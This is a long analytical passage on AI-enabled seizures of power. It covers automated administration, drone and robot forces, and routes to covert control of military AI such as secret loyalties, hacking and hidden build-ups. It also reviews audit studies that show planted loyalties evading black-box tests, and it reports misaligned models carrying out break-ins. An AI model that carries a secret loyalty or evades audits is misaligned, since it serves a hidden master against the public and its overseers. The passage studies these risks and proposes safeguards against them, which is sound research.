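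The method produced obvious mistakes. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) gives the example of an anthology of short stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, which officials using ChatGPT had labelled as DEI. Government lawyers argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument and ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She had temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, but her final ruling came thirteen months after the grants were cancelled, longer than some of the consolidation periods in the earlier arithmetic.

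Most of the time saved came from skipping the careful review that the agency normally gave its grants. Even without AI, one person who spent two minutes on each of 1,400 descriptions would have finished in about 47 hours. AI made that review easier to skip by producing a written reason for every cancellation without anyone having to know much about the project.

DOGE also asked federal employees to list what they had done each week, and Rozenshtein said in his lecture that it used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He was less sure in the later conversation with Goldsmith, where he said that DOGE had been largely "a sort of shambles" and that it was unclear how much of this it had actually done.

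Some narrower tasks do run with few people or none. Rozenshtein reports that automatic systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year. With the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses video, 20 people can do what used to take 2,000. But in May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had yet to transform the executive branch as a whole, and that governments are slow to adopt software. They weren't sure whether the technology or the bureaucracy was the cause. In the Emirati schedule, at least, much of the time so far has been spent on approvals and training.

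### Routine work and everything else

Rozenshtein estimates that perhaps 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as who gets a benefit or how much import duty someone owes. These would be the easiest decisions to automate. A model could score every asylum application, and the White House could set the scoring to be as strict or lenient as it liked. But automating a large share of decisions may let a ruler do without only a much smaller share of officials.

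Suppose an office handles a million benefit claims a year. Of these, 95 percent are routine and take an official ten minutes each, while the other 5 percent involve missing papers, family disputes or suspected fraud and take five hours each. At 1,600 working hours a year, the office needs about 255 people. If AI takes over every routine claim, it makes 95 percent of the decisions, but the office still needs 156 people for the rest.

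More capable AI could do much of the remaining work too, particularly where the main difficulty is reading a long file. It would have more trouble where the facts aren't in any file. A district officer finds out whether a farmer's well has really run dry, or which of two families has always grazed a field, by going there and knowing whom to believe. AI could interview people by phone, but they may not tell the truth to a system working for a usurper.

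Some decisions also work only if people accept them. A court ruling takes less effort to carry out when the loser accepts it than when police have to enforce it. In a paper on regulating AI, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) warns that delegating decisions to AI systems may undermine the legitimacy of those decisions. That seems even more likely when the systems belong to someone who took power illegally. Acheampong quickly found a new electoral commissioner, but the announced victory didn't end the strikes, and using AI to count the votes instantly wouldn't have solved that problem.

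A ruler who is still consolidating power doesn't need to govern well. Paying soldiers, police and pensioners on time may matter more than settling grazing rights. Payments are routine, and in a state that already runs them on software, a ruler with capable AI and working passwords could perhaps keep them going from the first weeks of a civil service strike. Replacing most of the administration would probably still take years, at least with AI like that used by governments in 2026, and the ruler would have to keep many of the old officials in the meantime.

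## Replacing soldiers and police who might refuse

A new ruler can keep reluctant officials at work as long as someone will arrest those who stop. If soldiers and police won't make the arrests, the ruler cannot enforce any other order either. Their refusal is the strongest limit on someone who has just seized power, so the invented example of a critical path allowed 36 months for securing the soldiers and police, longer than for any other task.

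### What happens when the police don't shoot

Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, lost an election on 24 September 2000 and refused to accept the result. On the night of 4 October, the commander of an elite police unit promised an opposition leader that the unit would not intervene if protesters left it alone. The next day hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade, and some of them broke into the parliament and the state television building. The police used tear gas, but most of them didn't shoot and many left their posts. Milošević conceded on 6 October.

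Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies protest movements, argues that large crowds matter because they can make people the regime depends on change sides, and that such shifts do much to explain when a campaign succeeds. Chenoweth gave Serbia as an example in an interview for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known figures. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones.

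The article also recorded whether security forces had defected, meaning that they had stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not counting ordinary desertion. It reports that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when this happened. That can't be a ratio of probabilities, because about 48 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no such defections. It is closer to a ratio of odds. If a campaign had a 25 percent chance of success (odds of one to three), defections would raise that chance to about 94 percent, leaving partial successes aside. For violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference.

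The estimate rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns, and soldiers may change sides because they see that a campaign is already winning. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their data can't establish causes, since it doesn't record the order of events. It also leaves out movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them. So the factor of 46 probably overstates how much defections help campaigns succeed, although even a much smaller effect would seriously endanger a new ruler.

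Protesters can't count on defections just because their protest is peaceful. In the 2008 data, nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) distinguished between kinds of disloyalty and found that nonviolent campaigns make only certain kinds of large-scale loyalty shifts more likely.

Rulers can also overcome refusals without machines, if they have time and enough other troops. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it into Beijing to enforce martial law. Crowds stopped the first columns that tried to enter the city. The leadership jailed Xu, replaced him and brought in more units, and about two weeks later the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square. The Communist Party had about three million soldiers to draw on, whereas someone who has just taken power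 with a few battalions may have no other troops to send.

### A loyal tenth

In the earlier example of an army with ten battalions, one battalion could win if the other nine commanders each concluded that resistance was hopeless. If all ten battalions were machines, the loyal tenth that Davidson described to AXRP would win because the other nine were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

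The plotter then doesn't have to persuade the nine battalions of anything. A rule written years earlier would keep them in their depots even if everyone knew that the plotter had only one battalion. Human officers can change their minds when they learn that a claim of victory was false, as German officers did in July 1944, but such news wouldn't change the rule.

A designer who worries about armed robots taking sides between a president and a legislature might have them stop until the dispute is over, and this rule could easily look like a sensible precaution. The alternative is to have the robots judge which orders are lawful. Davidson and colleagues would like military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, but they expect people to be reluctant to trust it with such decisions. At present, military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are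 responsible for keeping to the law. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, nobody will be left to object to an unlawful order.

The length of the consolidation period depends mostly on what happens to the other nine battalions after the first night. Human commanders who gave in could still turn against the ruler, but idle machines cannot switch sides on their own, so whoever has the authority to reactivate them gets all nine battalions at once. If that authority belongs to the president's office, a president who had just carried out an executive coup might finish in a day what took 36 months in the invented example. If reactivation requires the agreement of several commanders and the legislature, the plotter holds the capital but faces nine battalions that others could still reactivate.

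So the argument depends heavily on whom the machines obey. Davidson thinks that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president as commander in chief. Davidson and colleagues also describe a less deliberate route, in which a government in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first. They recommend that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. (Hidden control of the weapons would get round such safeguards, and raises separate questions.)

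It also depends on how much of the army consists of machines. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers and 10,000 armed robots, and a tenth of the robots obey the plotter. Those 1,000 robots are less than 1 percent of the force, and the rule that keeps the other robots idle doesn't apply to the soldiers. The plotter still has to convince human commanders, though from a stronger position. Unlike the Soviet junta of August 1991, the plotter could be sure that an attack on parliament would go ahead, and commanders deciding whether to resist would know it too.

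### What still needs a crew in late 2026

Nobody could carry out Davidson's scenario with the weapons of late 2026, because nearly all armed drones and robots still depend on people. The exceptions include the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 and which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on its own, and attack drones that circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. These weapons operate where almost anything that fits a simple description is a legitimate target, unlike in a city square. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, says that weapons able to kill without supervision are not new, but that armed forces' use of modern AI in a much wider range of situations is both new and urgent.

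Few of the unmanned weapons used in the war in Ukraine are autonomous. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both build millions of unmanned systems a year and that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. Pilots steer most of them through a video feed. A growing number are connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable so that the enemy can't jam the signal.

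AI mostly helps drones with the last part of their flight. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module for about $300 that guides a drone to its target. Such guidance lets a drone keep going if it loses contact after the pilot has chosen what to hit. A 2025 estimate is that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Drones can also coordinate in swarms, but at least one pilot still controls each swarm, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler concludes that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot and often a crew. This includes ground robots, which in Ukraine have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded.

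The United States has far fewer small drones. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to have 340,000 small drones built by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028, although the factories to build that many don't exist yet. American manufacturers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.

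Production can go faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But a drone that flies a long way and explodes is not much use to a ruler trying to control a city.

A ruler doesn't need to eliminate operators altogether, because having fewer of them already means fewer people who might refuse. Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 small drones over the capital day and night, with operators working three shifts and taking no days off:

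| Operators per drone | On each shift | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators for each drone | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| One operator for each drone | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One operator for 20 drones | 50 | 150 |
| One operator for 200 drones | 5 | 15 |

A new ruler would struggle to find 6,000 skilled pilots willing to fire on a crowd. But if AI let each pilot supervise 20 drones instead of flying one, the ruler would need only 300 pilots and could fill those posts with relatives and old comrades.

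Maintenance would then need more people than flying. If a small drone can fly for half an hour, the fleet needs 2,000 fresh batteries an hour. If each worker changes 30 an hour, the ruler would need about 67 workers per shift, or about 200 over a day of three shifts, compared with 150 operators. Automatic charging stations could replace most of these workers, and drones could wait on rooftops instead of flying all the time. Someone would still have to repair the stations and bring in spare parts. Mechanics who oppose the ruler could do bad repairs instead of openly refusing to work.

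Drones are also suited to only part of what soldiers and police do. They could watch a barracks or attack vehicles that leave it, which might be enough to keep a hostile battalion inside. They can't search a flat or guard a prisoner, and they can't keep people out of a ministry without hurting them. For those tasks, a ruler would need police officers or robots with hands.

Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including a share of its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Keeping 10,000 robots on duty all year would cost about $1.6 billion at $18 an hour, or $88 million at $1, which even a fairly poor government could afford. But the lower figure was a projection. Low running costs would also be of little use to a ruler unless the robots could do a police officer's work, and Davidson and colleagues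 say robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

AI has made much faster progress in choosing targets. According to an American intelligence official quoted by Steckler, image recognition raised the number of targets the Pentagon's Project Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. A new ruler could use such a system to direct loyal troops more efficiently, but would still need them.

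### When the supplier refuses

The companies that make military AI can refuse too. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025.

The largest dispute so far began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

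On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. This label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the exclusion in court, but on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed Pentagon contracts without the restrictions Anthropic wanted, and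 some of their employees had resigned over it.

This dispute gives some idea of how long a supplier's refusal can delay a government that has other suppliers, although nobody involved was seizing power and the court found that the government had acted within the law. The department allowed itself six months to remove one company's software, and it could sign contracts with competitors in the meantime. A company that runs its model on its own servers could cause more trouble by switching it off during a crisis, but one that has already handed over a copy can withhold little except updates and repairs.

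ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in the use of lethal force. It argues from the operational risks of military AI, but such a law would also keep people in a position to refuse. A usurper would ignore the law, but if engineers had built the weapons to require human approval for each attack, the usurper would have to find people willing to give it or have the weapons rebuilt, and either would take time.

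### Steckler's objections

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at the research organization GovAI, makes a broader case for doubt in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026). The essay is about rogue AI, meaning AI that tries to take power for itself. To defeat an army, such an AI would have to take over the army's weapons, build its own, or get soldiers to stand down. Steckler thinks each obstacle could be overcome, but that overcoming all of them is unlikely and would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger.

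The American armed forces have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Their equipment is mostly guarded, offline and operated by human crews. Steckler, who as a company commander was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns, writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. The drones, too, need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

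A human usurper, such as a general who takes over an army of tanks and helicopters, also needs people to drive and fly them, and AI can't replace those people until someone replaces the equipment. Armies change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US Army recently took twelve years to introduce a new fitness test.

Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent would remove many of these delays, partly because people at every level would want the new technology to work. A usurper could declare an emergency and spend as much as in wartime, but wouldn't have that kind of support. Officers who suspect the robots are meant to replace them have a strong reason to find fault with the tests.

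Other objections apply much less to people than to AI. Keeping weapons offline and under guard stops a hacker, but a president or a general can order someone to open the armoury. Steckler also doubts that armed forces would be careless enough to hand control to AI, but a human ruler might do so on purpose. Human plotters have always tried to get soldiers to stand down, and have often succeeded. Soldiers would probably resist a machine that claimed to rule them more readily than they would a general they had served under for years.

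The size of the American armed forces may also matter less than it seems, because plotters don't have to fight most of them. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A few thousand robots might therefore be enough to take a capital, even if the government has two million soldiers elsewhere.

This reply is good for seizing power but weaker for consolidating it, because the forces that stood aside still have their weapons. A thousand robots can surround a parliament, but they can't occupy every barracks in a large country or keep its ports open. If distant units refuse to accept the new government, the ruler needs many more machines or has to negotiate.

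A small automated force could still protect the ruler personally, which might be its greatest value in the first years. Bodyguards have often helped to overthrow the rulers they protected, and a plot by colleagues usually has to capture or kill the ruler. Suppose a new ruler faces a reversal rate of 0.3 a year, with two thirds of the danger coming from coups, as in Svolik's count. If a robot guard halved the danger from coups and changed nothing else, the chance of removal over a 36-month consolidation period would fall from 59 to 45 percent. The period would still last 36 months, because the ruler would still depend on a human army.

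How much AI shortens this task therefore depends mostly on how automated the army already is when power is seized. A ruler who took over a force like those of 2026 would probably need years to replace enough soldiers and police, and would have to pay, flatter and watch them in the meantime, as earlier rulers did. But a government might already have automated its army for another reason, such as fear of a foreign rival, and whoever then seized power with the authority to command that army could avoid most of the wait.

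## Gaining control of automated systems before the seizure is visible

AI that speeds up the work after a seizure of power still leaves opponents some time, because that work begins in public. But a plotter who already controls an automated army on the day of the coup has finished the slowest task before anyone else knows it has started. Some secret preparation has always been possible. Turkish officials, for instance, had probably compiled most of their list of suspect judges before the 2016 coup attempt. But no general could secretly win over a hundred thousand soldiers in advance, because one of the first few dozen would probably report it. One person might be able to secretly gain control of an automated army without recruiting anyone.

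### Two clocks

Such a seizure can be timed from the first hidden step or from the plotters' announcement that they have taken power. The consolidation period is measured from the announcement.

Suppose a plotter begins four years before the coup, and AI speeds up none of the tasks in the invented example of a critical path:

| Task | Total time | Done in secret | Left after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
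| Identifying opponents | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Building a monitoring system | 18 months | 18 months | None |
| Securing officials | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Securing the security forces | 36 months | 36 months | None |

On the public clock, consolidation takes 12 months, compared with 36 months without preparation, so opponents have two years less to respond. On the hidden clock, the whole project takes 60 months, two years longer than an ordinary coup. If the plotter had also secured the officials in advance, the public period would be zero, and people could no longer change the outcome by the time it was announced.

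A plotter who prepares in secret for four years before announcing the seizure of power could be exposed at any time. At a reversal rate of 0.3 a year, preparation lowers the chance of removal after the announcement from 59 percent to 26 percent. But if the rate of exposure is 0.15 a year (about a one in seven chance each year) and exposure always ends the plot, the overall chance of failure is 59 percent with or without preparation. At any higher exposure rate, preparing in secret is riskier than seizing power first and facing three years of possible removal.

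### Four routes to prior control

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup.

| Route | What must already exist | Who could do it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one person | Autonomous forces that put this person's orders first | A head of state or senior officer | Nothing is secret, though few people may see the danger |
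| Secret loyalty | Autonomous forces that depend on AI from a compromised project | Most likely the head of an AI project | Audits, training records, employees |
| Hacking | Autonomous forces with weaknesses in common | A few people with much better hacking AI than the defenders | Security checks, records of how people use the AI |
| Hidden build-up | AI that can design weapons, and robots or factories that can make them | The head of a dominant AI company, or a head of state | Inspectors, or officials who oversee procurement |

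The first three routes need a military that has already automated much of its fighting force, which none had done by late 2026.

With open loyalty, the preparation happens in plain sight. A president could present the loyalty as the normal chain of command, perhaps during tensions with China. Davidson told AXRP that this would take political strength but not a brilliant AI adviser, because the strategy is obvious. Opponents with equally good AI couldn't do much about it, because they couldn't install their own software on government-owned robots.

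This route makes it even harder to say when an executive coup begins. If the seizure starts once no court, legislature or election can stop the leader, it might start when the army receives its last batch of obedient robots. The leader might not give an illegal order until a year later. By the time most people recognized the coup, it might be too late to reverse it, even though they would have had years of warning.

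Secret loyalty is technically harder. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialized systems rather than one general-purpose model that steers every drone and tank, so an AI company could not directly control the army by selling it a compromised model. The company's AI would have to design the specialized systems so that one person ultimately controlled them all. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for Chinese spies in their supply chains. Davidson thinks the scheme might turn out to be impossible.

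Hacking may need the least preparation, but it gives the least secure control. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a president uses superior hacking AI to disable some of the army's machines and uses the rest to impose martial law. A president in that position could then order the army's own engineers to make this control permanent. An outsider would have to keep hold of the machines while their owners tried to retake them, so most of the work of securing the army would still remain.

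The hidden build-up is the only route that doesn't require the state to have automated its forces. In the scenario for this route, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. Its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones only when the government tries to break the company up. Outsiders can see the factories all along but may not know what the company's AI can do with them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, which could let them accumulate power undetected. The new ruler would still have to deal with the country's own soldiers.

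### What Nathan Reeves has finished on the day of the coup

Davidson and colleagues' fullest scenario combines open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project under a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he orders these systems to make all future ones secretly loyal to him. No outside organization can detect this, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

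The scenario doesn't say how many years this takes or what happens the next morning. Its events can be compared with the five tasks of consolidation:

| Task | On the day of the coup |
|---|---|
| Identify opponents | Not mentioned |
| Neutralize them | Robots surround the president, and military leaders can't countermand them. Congress, the courts and state governors don't appear |
| Secure the administration | Not mentioned |
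| Secure the security forces | Largely finished for the machines. The scenario doesn't mention police or any remaining human soldiers |
| Detect new organizing | Not mentioned, though control of military communications would help against officers |

So Reeves has largely completed one of the five tasks, the one that takes longest. In the invented example, the slowest remaining task would be securing officials, which takes 24 months without AI. If the loyal machines removed all danger from military coups, which account for two thirds of the assumed reversal rate, the rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 a year, and the chance of removal over those 24 months would be 18 percent.

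Reeves would probably have more trouble with officials than a president who carries out an executive coup. The president has a party, voters and appointees in every department, while Reeves is a little-known scientist. He could do little to make tax officials and governors cooperate except threaten them. His AI might be able to replace many of them, but there is no mention in the scenario of anyone connecting it to the tax records.

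Reeves can also use the AI's secret loyalty only once. After the robots surround the White House, everyone knows that they obey him, and other institutions that run the project's AI have good reason to disconnect it. If they can manage without it, he loses much of his hidden advantage within days. But hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on the AI may have to keep using it even though they know it is loyal to him.

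### How likely is discovery?

Long preparation gives other people more chances to notice. For human conspiracies, the number of people involved matters as much as the time. If each of 100 conspirators had a 1 percent chance a year of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one did so within four years would be 98 percent. With two conspirators, it would be about 8 percent. AI could make the smaller group large enough, since one compromised model can be copied into any number of institutions without more recruits.

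Copying also increases the risk of discovery. Evidence against one copy of a model counts against all of them, whereas a spy who is caught may reveal little about other spies. The risk continues after the model passes its first inspection. Davidson told AXRP that if a company kept an old model in storage, someone might find its secret loyalty five years later with a test that didn't exist when the company trained it.

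Developers can also discover a compromise too late to prevent serious damage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence compromises an American AI coding agent and the developer finds out nine months after release. By then, the attackers have used flaws the agent left in other software to break into banks and military systems, and the damage takes years to repair.

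Whether anyone notices depends partly on how closely people watch AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors there flagged about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. People still made the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But a project in which hardly anyone reads what the AI is doing is now much closer to Reeves's project than it was a year earlier.

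*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, argues that this kind of monitoring matters less than it seems. A human plotter has to tell the AI what to do, probably in plain language. People write far less than the AI does, so someone could check their instructions even if nobody could keep up with the AI's work. These checks would work well against a researcher acting alone, but less well against a chief executive who could exempt their own conversations.

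Auditors have had mixed success at finding hidden objectives in models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and found that an auditor's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that testing a model from outside rarely reveals a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knows whom it serves, and often fails even then. Checking the training data worked better in their study.

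Auditors may be able to test for a secret loyalty even if they don't know whom it serves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that they would have about 25 people to consider first, such as company heads and senior officials, and at most about 2,000 if they included every insider. They could test for loyalty to each person in turn, but they would have no similar list of possibilities for an AI that had developed unwanted goals by accident.

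Audits have also missed problems that nobody planted. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not alerted it to the serious misalignment behind several break-ins by its models. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published shortly before, reported that normal behavioural tests could hardly reveal a model deliberately trained to behave badly. So a clean result from such tests is only weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

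The models' abilities may still be the main limit. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence and independence to pursue someone's interests secretly across many situations, though they thought this could change soon. A cruder bias is already possible. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, people discovered in July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended.

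A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, suggested that anyone who built an AI that deceived everyone else should worry that it was deceiving them too. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the AI widely would already have accepted most of that risk, but agreed that a plotter would want to deploy it in the army faster than caution allowed, so fear of misalignment might hold some people back.

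When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the figure "very made up". Open loyalty seems the most plausible of the four routes because it needs neither secrecy nor a technical breakthrough, but it also gives opponents the most warning.

### How safeguards change the timing

Safeguards can make secret preparation slower and easier to discover. They can also force plotters to do more of the work after they announce the seizure, when opponents know what they are facing.

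Buying military AI from several suppliers makes it harder for a plotter to control all of it secretly. If a plotter has a 67 percent chance of keeping an AI's secret loyalty hidden at one supplier for four years, the chance of doing so at three unrelated suppliers is only 30 percent. But a loyal tenth of the army could be enough if the other machines stay idle, so machines from other suppliers must be able to intervene. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. This protection fails if one company is so far ahead that its AI designs everyone's weapons, or if the same foreign intelligence service has infiltrated all the suppliers.

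Divided command mainly guards against AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues propose that large groups of autonomous weapons should take orders only through several human officers, or only with the approval of several senior people and perhaps a court. A president would then have to persuade those people on the day of the coup, as a plotter in a human army would, and keep them loyal afterwards. Most of the 36 months needed to secure the army would again come after the seizure was visible. Secret loyalties and hacking bypass the chain of command, so Davidson and colleagues also want off-switches that don't depend on the AI's cooperation. These would help after the coup had begun, provided the plotters hadn't captured the people who controlled them.

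Independent audits could expose a plot while it is still hidden. If they raised the rate of exposure from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the chance of catching a four-year plot would rise from 33 to 86 percent. Davidson and colleagues warn that checks at the time of purchase may come too late, because AI inside the developer could already have been loyal to someone for several model generations. Auditors would need access to the training data and to older models, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments not to get their testing tools from the company whose AI they are testing.

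If robots are bound by rules to follow the law and refuse to surround the White House during a coup, the plotter will have gained little from years of preparation. But this protection can fail suddenly in an executive coup. If the leader packs the highest court and it approves the leader's orders, every law-abiding machine might start to obey on the same day, while human officers might take months to accept the ruling. Davidson therefore suggests that AI should predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, though Filan points out that good faith is hard to define.

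Filan also worried that law-abiding AI could make countries too stable, since the founding of the United States was illegal. The opposition would face the same problem after a seizure of power. If the new ruler had rewritten the law, an AI that followed it strictly might refuse to help anyone trying to restore the old government.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. But dismissing the auditors or changing who commands the robots would annoy other powerful people and might alert them. Davidson and colleagues also think many potential plotters are opportunists who would act if they found themselves with a loyal army but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get one.

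## Whether AI also speeds up the opposition

If AI speeds up planning, communication and analysis for plotters, it should also help the judges, officers, unions and students who want to reverse a seizure of power. The two effects could cancel out if the reversal rate rose by the same factor as the consolidation period shrank.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that they might have worse AI, or might have nowhere to use it. If AI runs a government agency and has the legal authority to make its decisions, opponents could use their own AI to criticize those decisions, but not to issue different ones. Resistance is easier in an agency where people still do the work, because a clerk can ask another model for help.

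### What resistance needs

Counter-mobilization is organized resistance by citizens, officials, legislators or soldiers to a seizure of power. It can't start until someone notices what is happening, which is harder in an executive coup than when there are tanks in the streets. In September 2024 a South Korean opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, warned that President Yoon Suk Yeol was considering martial law, citing Yoon's appointment of old schoolmates and allies to top security posts. Most people dismissed the warning as fantasy, according to AFP's *24 hours of chaos* (2024), but Yoon declared martial law that December.

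AI that read every appointment, decree and military contract might spot such a pattern sooner. But Kim had already spotted it, and people didn't believe him. They might believe an AI system with a good record of predictions, unless it came from a company that supported the ruler. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional merger of two AI companies that would concentrate a great deal of power. When people ask their AI advisers about the merger, the advisers argue that it is good for the country, and they mostly run on those two companies' models.

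Opponents also need common knowledge that others will resist. In the army with ten battalions again, suppose each of the nine commanders who prefer the old government would resist if at least four others did. Each could send a secret pledge to a computer system that reveals nothing until it has five pledges, then tells those five commanders about one another. Simple software could do this, but AI could also talk with each commander to work out what they would really do, and on what conditions.

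The commanders would have to trust the system, though. The ruler could set up a false one to collect names, or steal the pledges from a real one, which would give him a better list of disloyal officers than any scorecard. Either side can also use AI to imitate a respected general's voice. If officers stop believing recordings, they may rely more on what they can see, which helps whoever has troops in the capital.

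At first sight, AI seems most useful to opponents for coordination. It can plan routes, translate leaflets and answer thousands of volunteers' questions at once. It can also help protect people, for example by explaining how to encrypt a laptop or rewriting a statement so its style no longer points to its author. Such rewriting would be some defence against the models that matched anonymous accounts to real people.

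To win support from abroad, opponents need evidence of what is happening. AI could take a day to sort thousands of phone videos by place and time, work that used to take investigators weeks. But AI also produces convincing fakes, so a ruler can claim that a genuine video of a shooting is fake.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's martial law is a good test of how fast a modern society can respond. The times below come mostly from AFP and *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024), and some come from later testimony.

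| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:24 pm | Yoon appears on national television without warning and declares martial law |
| 10:30 pm | The defence minister threatens to punish commanders who disobey |
| 10:40 pm | Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreams his drive to the National Assembly and asks people to join him |
| 11:28 pm | The army announces controls on the media and a halt to political activity |
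| About midnight | More than 150 of the 300 lawmakers have arrived, enough to hold a vote |
| 12:27 am | Helicopters carrying special forces are landing at the Assembly |
| 12:36 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the building |
| 12:50 am | Yoon orders commanders to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out |
| 1:03 am | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| 1:11 am | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
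| 4:29 am | Yoon says in a second address that he will accept the vote |
| 4:30 am | The cabinet lifts martial law |

Lee's livestream lasted nearly 23 minutes and ended with him climbing over a fence into parliament's grounds. BBC's *Fear, fury and triumph* says hundreds of people responded to his call, and AFP counted thousands of protesters there that night. He could stream because the networks stayed on. The Christian Science Monitor's *Martial law for a moment* (2024) notes that the decree banned "fake news" and put all media under military command, but the army took no immediate steps to enforce it.

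The constitution mattered as much as the phones. It lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so lawmakers and protesters all knew where to go and what had to happen there. The opposition also held most of the seats. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, argues that overriding President Yoon would have been practically impossible if his party had held the majority. By Kwak's count, 19 members of Yoon's party joined the vote.

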